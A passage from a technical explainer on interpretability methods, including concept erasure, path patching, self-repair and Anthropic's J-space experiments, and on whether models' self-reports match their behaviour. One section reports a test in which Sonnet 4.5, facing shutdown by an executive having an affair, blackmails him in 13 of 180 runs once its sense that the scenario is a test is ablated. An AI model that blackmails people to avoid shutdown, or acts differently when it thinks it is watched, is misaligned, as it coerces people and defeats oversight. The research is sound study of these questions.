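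Directions for related concepts often overlap. Mazaheri's directions for 20 languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 (0 means at right angles and 1 means identical), so removing one language's direction also removed part of every other's. To test whether a direction mattered, he first copied the residual stream from a passage in one language into a run on a passage in another. The model then sometimes chose the symbol for the copied language. Projecting out that language's direction at layer 39 lowered the rate of such answers by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how he paired the passages. The rate still fell when he projected out only the part of the direction that didn't overlap with the other 19. But at least half of the copied language's influence remained, so something else in the residual stream also carried it.

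### Erasing a subspace

If many directions carry a concept, researchers can erase all of them. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats until a new classifier fails. This can take hundreds of directions. *LEACE* (2023) reached the same end in one step by proving that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. Its formula is

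*r*(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is then subtracted from *x*. Among all linear edits that meet the condition, this one changes the activations least on average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply deleting a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and already vary equally, without correlations, in every direction.

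LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a neuron is always 0 on cautious prompts and is either 1 or −1, equally often, on risky ones. Its average is 0 on both kinds of prompt, so LEACE doesn't change it. Yet squaring its value identifies every risky prompt, and an MLP can compute something like a square. *MANCE* (2026) therefore trains a new nonlinear classifier after an erasure to measure what remains. Later layers may also recompute the concept from other information, so *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases it at every layer.

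Erasing a concept removes it for every later part of the model that uses it, including the parts that guide behaviour. A variant called SPLINCE is more selective. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it gives the same guarantee as LEACE but preserves the activations' covariance with the labels of a chosen task. A researcher could try to erase caution while preserving the activations' covariance with the choice of bet. But if caution and the choice always coincide, no edit can do both, because erasing one correlation erases the other.

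Amnesic probing tests whether a model needs some information by erasing it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers check that a classifier can find the information, erase it, and measure how much the model's performance on its main task drops. They compare this with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Then they add the correct labels back, which should restore performance if the missing information caused the drop.

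They applied this to grammatical information in BERT, an early language model that predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any erasure. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after erasing the named information, then after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Method | Dependencies between words | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
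| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP removed 779 directions for dependencies and 765 for fine parts of speech, but removing as many random directions did even more damage, so its low scores are little evidence about grammar. LEACE and mean projection, which removes one direction per class based on class averages, removed only 41 for dependencies and 45 for fine parts of speech. Removing that many random directions did almost no damage, so the losses can be attributed to the missing grammatical information. A researcher who erased a self-description with INLP and skipped the random comparison could easily mistake general damage for lost access.

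### Blocking attention

Information about a passage reaches a later question through attention, so researchers can block it by setting the attention weights between those positions to zero. They usually do this by masking the scores before the softmax, which makes the remaining weights rise to sum to 1 and so also amplifies the information the head takes from other positions. If a head gives weights of 0.5 to the passage, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to an instruction, blocking the passage raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

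Blocking leaves each position's own computation in place, along with any information that travels through a third position or an unblocked layer. Behaviour that uses the same state can therefore survive if it happens at other positions. A model could lose the route from the Spanish passage to the question about its language and still write Spanish elsewhere. But a complete block would prevent the model from answering any question about the passage, so researchers need to block only some heads or layers. They then need to check that other information still gets through, using something like Mazaheri's question about question marks.

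Milder versions change how a head attends without silencing it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head give equal weight to its own position and all earlier ones, so it passes on an average instead of selecting among them. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) ablates heads while holding all attention weights at their values from an unmodified run. The ablation can then change the information that later heads carry, but not where they attend. The results were similar when the attention weights were not held fixed.

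### Path patching

Only path patching is designed to cut one route leading from an internal state and leave the others intact. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. The same method could be applied to the route from an internal state of caution to a model's description of itself.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, where the stakes look low, and on a changed prompt, where they look high. Record all activations in both runs.
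2. Choose a sender, such as a component that writes the caution direction, and a receiver, such as a later attention head that might carry caution into the report.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its changed value. Freeze the other attention heads at their clean values, so that the change cannot reach the receiver through them, and record the value the receiver would now take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiver at that recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.
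5. Measure the effect on the report. Repeat the procedure with the same sender and receiver on a prompt that ends in a bet, and measure the effect on the choice.

This tests whether the route can carry caution into the report. To cut the route, the researcher starts from the high-stakes run and passes the clean value along it. If the report depends on that route and the choice does not, the rating should fall and the bet should stay cautious. Step 5 requires the same receiver in both tasks, because a component that acts only when the model answers questionnaires will not affect any bet, whatever state it reads.

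In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute their outputs during step 3, so the "direct" route can pass through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes. It makes a separate copy of each shared part of the network for every component that reads it, so one state can take different values on different routes. This yields exactly Pearl's path-specific effect.

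Ordinary patching cannot make these distinctions because altering a component affects everything downstream of it, as *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) points out. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or cancels its signal. If B were a head that seemed to carry caution into a report, path patching could show whether the caution depends on B to reach the report or B merely adjusts its strength.

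### Compensation by other components

When researchers ablate a component, others often compensate for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads supply the right name after researchers ablate the heads that normally do so. Self-repair can create a false dissociation between report and behaviour. If a cut disables the usual route to both, and backup components restore only the behaviour, the behaviour appears never to have depended on that route.

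Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on when a component fails. In their account, some later units already oppose the component in ordinary runs, and ablating it releases them. One or two neurons in each of their models carried slightly more than half of the total effect on true-or-false answers. They varied the strength λ of those neurons and measured how much a later unit *r* contributed to the right answer. Within the normal range, the contribution followed a straight line:

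*E*ᵣ = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A negative slope γᵣ means that the unit opposes the neurons' signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units that could be tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B reduced the margin in favour of the right answer by 2.1 in ordinary runs, but added 3.9 to it when the signal was strongly reversed.

Opposition between components is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested true-or-false answers at a single position, using units they had selected because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. They also tried GPT-2 small's name-completion task, where seven of the ten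 attention heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. The pattern may not hold for longer answers or self-descriptions, which neither task involves. Still, because a single ablation gives only one point on such a line, researchers can learn more by repeating a cut at several strengths within the normal range and checking whether the behaviour begins to change.

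### Damage that looks like lost access

An intervention can stop a model from reporting a state by harming its ability to answer at all. When Mazaheri zero-ablated the MLP at layer 39, accuracy fell by 22 points on the yes-or-no question about question marks but did not change on naming the language or choosing its symbol. If the self-report had been a yes-or-no answer and the behaviour a choice of symbol, the same damage would have looked like a clean separation of report from control.

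Copying the residual stream from another passage had reduced accuracy at choosing the right symbol from 92% to 19% by layer 48. Copying activations this late may overwrite the finished answer, in which case it no longer tests how the model uses the language.

Damage can also show up as missing data. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered, and none answered better than chance. In a small pilot, Mistral-7B gave no usable answer in 17% to 33% of runs, depending on the condition. In the main test, Ferrara scored how well reports separated altered from unaltered runs, with 0 as chance. The score was 0.004 when pairs with an unusable answer were dropped and −0.122 when unusable answers were counted as no detection. A model that stops giving valid answers after an intervention may not have lost access to anything.

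The format of the question matters too. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested models after erasing their knowledge of particular topics and found that the models did much worse when they had to write an answer than when they could pick it from four options. A model that cannot name its state may therefore still be able to pick out the right description of it.

### One reasoning step under two methods

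Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that the same step of written reasoning can look faithful or unfaithful depending on how researchers intervene. A faithful step helps produce what follows, while an unfaithful one merely justifies an answer the model reached in another way. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers with the reasoning already written in a standard format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed a digit, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the model continued with 641 or 541.

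Averaged over all the steps Kang and colleagues tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. For the second addition, the one in this example, it did so only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that the written number had little effect. But when they inserted the altered value partway through the network, insertions at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered answer, while earlier or later ones mostly produced the original.

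They suspected that early layers registered the inconsistency and that attention then shifted away from the altered number. To test this, they recorded attention weights on 20 other additions with no altered digits and imposed them on the altered problems. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. When they instead imposed weights recorded on other altered problems, the rate was 14.7%. Imposing attention weights therefore raised the rate only when the weights came from unaltered text.

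Altering a digit can change both the information that attention carries and where attention goes. The 21.1% figure includes both effects, while the 73.3% figure largely excludes changes in where attention goes. A researcher who altered only the text would therefore have judged the step mostly unfaithful, while one who also held attention fixed would have judged it mostly faithful. Neither figure is simply the step's true faithfulness, and the 73.3% comes from a state the model would not reach by itself. Both results come from one model on an easy task, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less strongly or not at all.

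Mazaheri's results also varied with choices that papers rarely report. He tested 42 components using four random pairings of passages. Between 15 and 23 had a significant effect under each pairing, but only 14 did under all four. He also patched three components that shifted an internal measure of the language by nearly the same amount, but their effects on the model's answer differed more than sevenfold. A change in what researchers can read inside a model is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do.

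### What "behaviour preserved" requires

Researchers who say that a cut removed a report but preserved behaviour are claiming that the behaviour did not change. A non-significant result can't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment can miss large changes. They need an equivalence test, for which they decide beforehand how much the behaviour can change and still count as preserved.

Suppose researchers choose a margin of 5 percentage points and find that safe bets fell by 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The 90% confidence interval runs from −4.3 to +2.3, which is wholly within the margin, so they can claim that the behaviour was preserved. With a standard error of 4, the interval runs from −7.6 to +5.6 and they cannot make that claim, even though the fall is not statistically significant in either case. Ferrara used the same kind of test but reported the narrowest margin that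 his data supported. That margin bounds the size of the effect, but a claim of preservation still needs a limit chosen before the researcher sees the result. *MANCE* similarly compares erasure methods under fixed limits on the damage they may do to other concepts.

The cut should also be compared with random removals that take out as many directions and as much of the activation's length. Ferrara argues that matching length is too weak a standard, because a random direction usually does less damage than a meaningful one. He instead adjusted the random change until it shifted the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real one did. The match was within about 1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral-7B the random change was about 40% too strong. If random removals of equal impact also lower the report and leave the behaviour intact, the report may simply be more fragile than the behaviour.

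Behaviour will survive any intervention that is too weak or that acts on something the task never used. The researcher should therefore remove the state from every route at once and confirm that the behaviour changes. The test of the report needs a similar check. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration, and the copy correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. His test could therefore have detected this ability in the other models if they had it.

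Finally, the model must still be able to answer other questions. The best comparison questions use the same format as the self-report and are about as difficult, but do not depend on the state. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tests both neighbouring topics and a broad exam, because damage can be local or general. If accuracy on such questions falls along with the accuracy of the self-report, or if more answers become unusable, the experiment does not show that the model lost access to its state.

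## Changing a report while automatic behaviour continues

The experiment that replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model say that word, rather than searching for a component that produces reports. They then tested what else depends on those directions. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the key ones also used Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

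### The Jacobian lens

Let *h* be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and let *z* be the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The layers in between compute *z* from *h* in a complicated, nonlinear way. But if a researcher changes *h* by a small amount δ, the change in *z* is close to linear:

*z*(*h* + δ) ≈ *z*(*h*) + (∂*z*/∂*h*)δ

The Jacobian ∂*z*/∂*h* is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the change in the *i*-th number of *z* per unit change in the *j*-th number of *h*. Multiplying the change in *z* by the unembedding matrix W gives the change in every token's score.

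A Jacobian from a single prompt depends heavily on that prompt. In a question about capitals, pushing an activation towards "France" raises the score of "Paris", which reflects the question as much as the activation. Gurnee and colleagues wanted what an activation disposes the model to say in general, so they averaged the Jacobian over all positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and a thousand short texts:

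Jℓ = E[∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*)]

The Jacobian lens applies this average to an activation, as if one matrix could replace all the remaining layers:

lens(*h*) = softmax(W norm(Jℓ*h*))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. The result is a ranked list of words. Each row of the matrix WJℓ corresponds to one word and is called that word's lens vector. Moving an activation along a word's lens vector raises that word's score, on average, either immediately or later in the text.

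An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which amounts to setting Jℓ to the identity matrix. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens produces sensible words earlier in the network. In one example, the model copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither.

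Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38, tend to show abstract concepts from there to about layer 92, and mainly show the next word after that.

### J-space and the coordinate swap

J-space is the set of activations that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. Without the limit on their number, lens vectors could combine to produce any activation, because the vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. J-space is not a subspace, so a researcher could not project it out with a method like LEACE. In a plane with three lens vectors and a limit of one at a time, J-space would be three rays, and most points would lie on none of them.

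An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. In Sonnet 4.5, these components never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

To exchange one concept for another, researchers put the lens vectors *v*ₛ of the source word and *v*ₜ of the target word side by side in a matrix V. They compute the coordinates *c* = V⁺*h*, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the combination of the two vectors closest to *h*. Then they swap the two coordinates, an operation written σ:

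*h*′ = *h* + V(σ(*c*) − *c*)

If *v*ₛ is (1, 0, 0), *v*ₜ is (0, 1, 0) and *h* is (3, 1, 5), the coordinates are 3 and 1 and the edited activation is (1, 3, 5). Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. Multiplying out the formula gives

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*ₛ − *c*ₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v*ₛ)

The size of the edit therefore depends on how much more strongly the source is present than the target. If neither word is present, the swap does almost nothing.

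Like an ablation, a coordinate swap reaches every later component, so behaviour that stays the same after the swap must either not depend on that direction or use the same information from somewhere else.

### Naming a language and continuing in it

The language experiment used eight short prose passages, each in a language that was obvious from the text but never named. The model answered several questions about each passage, with and without the language's lens vector swapped for another language's. The results for a Spanish passage with a swap to French were as follows.

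| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

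For the last task, the passage contained a French sentence, so if the model had compared that sentence with the swapped-in label "French", it should have found no switch. Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four tasks followed the swap on essentially every trial, and the answers to the last two were largely unaffected. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so the lens alone would not have revealed which tasks used the name.

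The author, the greeting and the currency are examples of control, not report, because in each case the model uses the language to select some other output. The swap changed the report along with some kinds of control but did not change other kinds, so it did not separate report from control in general.

A simpler explanation for why the continuation survived is that the swap covered only the tokens of the question. The activations at the passage were unchanged, including "Spanish" in J-space. A model that continues the passage can attend directly to those positions, and each Spanish word it writes makes further Spanish more likely. Finding the French sentence also requires comparing parts of the passage that the swap did not touch. The experiment shows that these two tasks do not need the language's label at the question, but not that they would still work if the label were removed everywhere.

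Eight passages are also too few to establish that behaviour was preserved in the strict sense. Even if none of the continuations had changed, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change would be 31%.

### Counting characters and breaking lines

The second experiment avoids the problem with positions. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to break each line in the right place, which requires some record of the line's length. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, to state the number of characters in a line, or to give the first letter of that number. They swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, at every position in the prompt.

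For one passage, the swap changed the stated count from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line still broke in the same place. The pattern was similar across the eleven passages. This time the swap edited all of J-space, so the model could not have recovered the original number from there.

But the swap may have had little to change. Number words appeared in the readout at twenty positions when the model had to state the count, but nowhere in the prompt when it was just continuing the text. If the coordinates for 46 and 66 are both near zero, the formula produces almost no edit, and the line break would have stayed in place even if a number in J-space could move it. Adding the vector for 66 at a fixed strength would better test whether it can.

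The absence of a count in J-space is better evidence than the swap, because the model still broke its lines correctly, and the same lens did find the count when a question called for it. This suggests that line-breaking uses a representation of length that the model does not put into words. However, the lens may not detect numbers in the form the model uses. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the subject of simple factual questions, such as "France" in a question about its capital. Swaps between countries produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words did so in none of 48. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or may represent them in J-like directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

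Neither experiment is therefore conclusive on its own. The language experiment swapped a clearly present label at only some positions, while the line-length experiment covered every position but had little to swap. Swapping the language label over both the passage and the question would change a clearly present label at every position.

Further evidence comes from properties such as tense and part of speech. When Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word of a passage, it chose an adjective where the grammar required one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the question before the same passage asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions.

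Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes, which are directions that detect a property from activations, and removed the J-space component from them. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the lens's ranking but barely changed the reading of the Python probe, which responded strongly to real Python code. For some properties, such as the past tense, a real example shifted the probe's reading by about six standard deviations while the property's name stayed far down the lens's ranking. The name of a property can evidently enter J-space without changing the model's underlying representation of that property, and the model can also represent properties whose names are not in J-space.

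### The small part of a concept that reaches words

Swapping lens vectors predictably changes what a model says, since Gurnee and colleagues derived those vectors from their effects on words. They therefore built representations of concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They divided the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

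The model then had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the chosen item for another that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers, and counted how often the new item entered the top five. They made the swap with the J-space parts, the remainders or the lens vectors themselves, and scaled every edit to the same size.

A similar experiment tested reasoning. The model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer, it has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For a set of 90 questions, Gurnee and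 colleagues again built representations of the unspoken step without the lens and split them into two parts. Here the J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
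| Remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows a test for mediation. Changing the remainder might lead later layers to derive the new concept and write it into J-space. The researchers blocked this route by clamping the relevant J-space coordinates. The effect on two-step answers fell from 28% to 6%, so most of it came through J-space.

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a concept's vector is split into a part that promotes words and a part that doesn't, the first part is likely to control which word the model says. The clamp has the same problem. It held the coordinates at every layer, and in the last layers a word's lens vector nearly coincides with the direction that makes the model output that word. Clamping the "rugby" coordinate there would stop the model from answering "rugby" almost regardless of how it had reached that answer.

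This objection applies much less to the two-step questions, because the output word ("6") differs from the concept that the researchers changed ("ant"). The lens vector for "ant" might still contain a little of "6", so Gurnee and colleagues checked by swapping the answers' own vectors at different depths. Swaps of the unspoken intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

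J-space can also determine a choice. In one pair of prompts, the model had just chosen option A and learned that the outcome had made it either "happy" or "sad". It then had to reply with a single letter to repeat the choice or switch. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both cases. This choice is closer to control, in the sense of acting on an internal state, than naming a currency is. However, the result is an illustration from only these two prompts, and the instructions named both strategies.

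In a variant of concept injection, Gurnee and colleagues added one lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the user's message. The model named the injected concept in most trials. It did so only when describing the supposed thought, so the vector did more than make the model say the word immediately. But the wording of the reply already claimed that the model had detected something, so the experiment tests whether a model can name an injected concept, not the harder yes-or-no question of whether it notices one.

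### Removing the strongest contents of J-space

Single swaps show the effect of changing one concept. To test J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each position and projected them out over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next words, so that the ablation would remove unspoken concepts rather than the words the model was about to write. They varied the width of the band to produce light, medium and heavy ablations.

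Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. The ablation changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary text much less. In a set of fourteen tasks, even heavy ablation had almost no effect on judging whether a review was positive, choosing the odd one out, judging whether a sentence was grammatical, answering MMLU multiple-choice questions or copying an answer out of a passage. It made the model worse at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and general-knowledge questions. On those tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5.

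The model's performance on arithmetic word problems held up far better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't need to hold the steps in J-space once it has written them down.

They interpret the pattern as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but it also matches a difference in answer format. In nearly all the unaffected tasks, the model picks from given options or copies from the text, and in most of the impaired ones it has to write its own answer. General knowledge is unaffected in a multiple-choice exam but impaired in open questions. Earlier work on erasing topics from models found a similar difference between writing an answer and selecting one, without using J-space to explain it.

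Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need J-space, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't need it. But under that definition, the claim that automatic behaviour doesn't need J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. The claim can be tested only on tasks that a researcher would have called automatic beforehand. Most people would probably have described continuing a text in the same language that way.

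A narrower ablation affected reports more than ordinary prediction. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most strongly copy J-space content from one position to another. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. On ordinary text, the most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions. Disabling random heads from the same layers changed it at 2% of positions and did not reduce the reports.

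The evidence as a whole supports the view that reports and flexible reasoning use a common medium, J-space, and that some automatic behaviour does not need it. The two-step questions are the best evidence for the first claim, and the correct line breaks without any visible count are the best evidence for the second. However, a common medium does not imply a shared generator, because many different contents pass through J-space. For example, a model's report that it is cautious and its choice of a safe bet could both use J-space and still depend on different vectors within it. Most of these experiments also concern facts about a text or the world, and few concern the model's own dispositions.

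One experiment that comes closer to such a case used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its written reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the remark appeared in 3% of runs and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

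A single intervention changed both what the model said about its situation and what it did. But the remark came before the action in the same text, so its absence may have contributed to the change in behaviour. Supplying the original reasoning during the ablation would separate this effect from any direct effect of the ablation on behaviour. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

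### Descriptions of experience

Gurnee and colleagues applied the ablation to prompts that asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness. They removed ten lens vectors per position in layers 38 to 54, because wider or later ablations tended to make the text incoherent. Three language-model grader prompts were used to judge whether each response used experiential language. The scores fell sharply on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but stayed close to normal after comparison edits of the same size. The altered models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached and mechanical way.

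Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words in 58% of the combinations of position and layer, and "feeling" in 17%. These words were much less common among the words the models were about to write, so the lens wasn't just repeating the text.

The ablation also removed experiential language from the models' descriptions of other people. When the models described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, the text read like a log of events. The ablation reduced experiential language in short stories too, while lowering their graded quality only slightly. J-space therefore seems to support a general ability to write about experience. The result doesn't show whether the original self-descriptions were grounded in a state of the model, since the same ablation removes experiential language about fictional people. Testing this would require an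 independent measure of the state being described, and there is no agreed measure for experience.

### The neuroscientists' response

The J-space work borrows from global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a network that makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's main developers, welcomed the results as a landmark. They singled out the language swap, which they called "a dream for neuroscientists", and noted that it altered deliberate answers but not routine prediction, as their theory predicts. They accept the continuation result without considering that the model might read the unedited passage.

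Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that J-space gives a model little insight into its own workings, as in earlier research at Anthropic, where a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so. They say the evidence is still insufficient. A model may be able to report the contents of J-space, such as an intermediate sum, without having access to the process that put them there.

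Their main reservations were about the comparison with the brain. Conscious access in people involves "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing change in brain activity when a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness. The first version of the Anthropic paper had not shown an equivalent. A capacity of about 25 concepts also looked too large to them, compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They also noted that the transformer lacks recurrent loops.

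Gurnee and colleagues responded with new experiments. They fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names inside ordinary sentences. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from around layer 38 the activations settled on one country or the other. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were in J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. These results bear on whether J-space is like the human workspace and have little to do with whether report and behaviour can be separated.

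In another test prompted by the exchange, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They instructed the model to name either the implied country or a different one, and removed the lens vector for the implied concept at different depths. Removing it in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it in earlier layers (38 to 54) had almost no effect when the model was supposed to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it.

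The early cut produced the opposite dissociation to the language swap, sparing verbal answers about the passage but impairing the model's use of the same concept to avoid a word. All 63 items were chosen because the model normally succeeded at both tasks, so any disturbance would be likely to cause some new failures. But an equal-sized edit to another concept in the same category caused far fewer. The two results are not a clean double dissociation, because they come from different tasks and interventions. They do show that J-space is not a uniform store that a model either has or loses, since the same word's vector has different uses at different depths.

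Dehaene and Naccache also proposed an analogue of trace conditioning, in which a person or animal has to connect two stimuli separated by a delay. In their theory, bridging the delay requires conscious access. For a language model, Lindsey suggested sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. In preliminary results, removing J-space impaired completion over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. If this holds up, this task, unlike the others, would show a single behaviour changing from automatic to J-space-dependent as the gap grows, while the format of the answer stays the same.

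### Open models

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the language and line-length experiments on the original models. It did publish its code and prompts, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models.

Anthropic also invited outside responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Besides the neuroscientists' essay, the collection contains one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Another, by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

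Mazaheri's ablation of Qwen3.6-27B impaired naming a passage's language far more than choosing the symbol paired with it. This raises a question for the J-space account, because looking up a symbol in a table that appears only in the prompt is a clear case of flexible use of the language, and should depend on J-space as much as naming does. The result does not contradict those on Claude, since he replaced everything at one layer, not just the J-space component, and used a different model. A coordinate swap on his symbol task would show whether naming and flexible use both depend on J-space in open models.

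## Moving self-description and choice separately

In most of the J-space experiments, models answered questions about a text or about the world. Researchers can also use a questionnaire to ask a model about its own willingness to take risks, then use a gambling task to test whether it acts as it described. In 2026 Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' self-descriptions with their choices in two studies, first by questioning the models and then by steering them.

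### Agreement within one conversation

In the first study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 11 models answered questionnaires about four kinds of behaviour and did a corresponding task for each. The questions followed the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict a specific act from a person's intentions and attitudes towards it. In one version, the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The first two columns show the correlation between report and behaviour, calculated within each model across about 54 variations in these settings and the questionnaire's wording, then averaged over models.

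| Behaviour | Report and behaviour, one conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one version and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the models' reports no longer agreed with their behaviour when the questionnaire was out of view. Their reports stayed fairly similar across the two versions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two versions was unrelated. The questionnaire had evidently been shaping the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The influence could have come from the model's own answers or from the questions, since asking a model about a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it.

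Agreement that persists across separate conversations is better evidence that one mechanism produces both self-descriptions and choices, but it doesn't establish this, because the shared system prompt or the model's training could have shaped each by a different route. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across the four tasks. Giving the models one of 30 characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next but did not restore the lost agreement in any model.

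### Two gambling tasks, two questionnaires and nine methods

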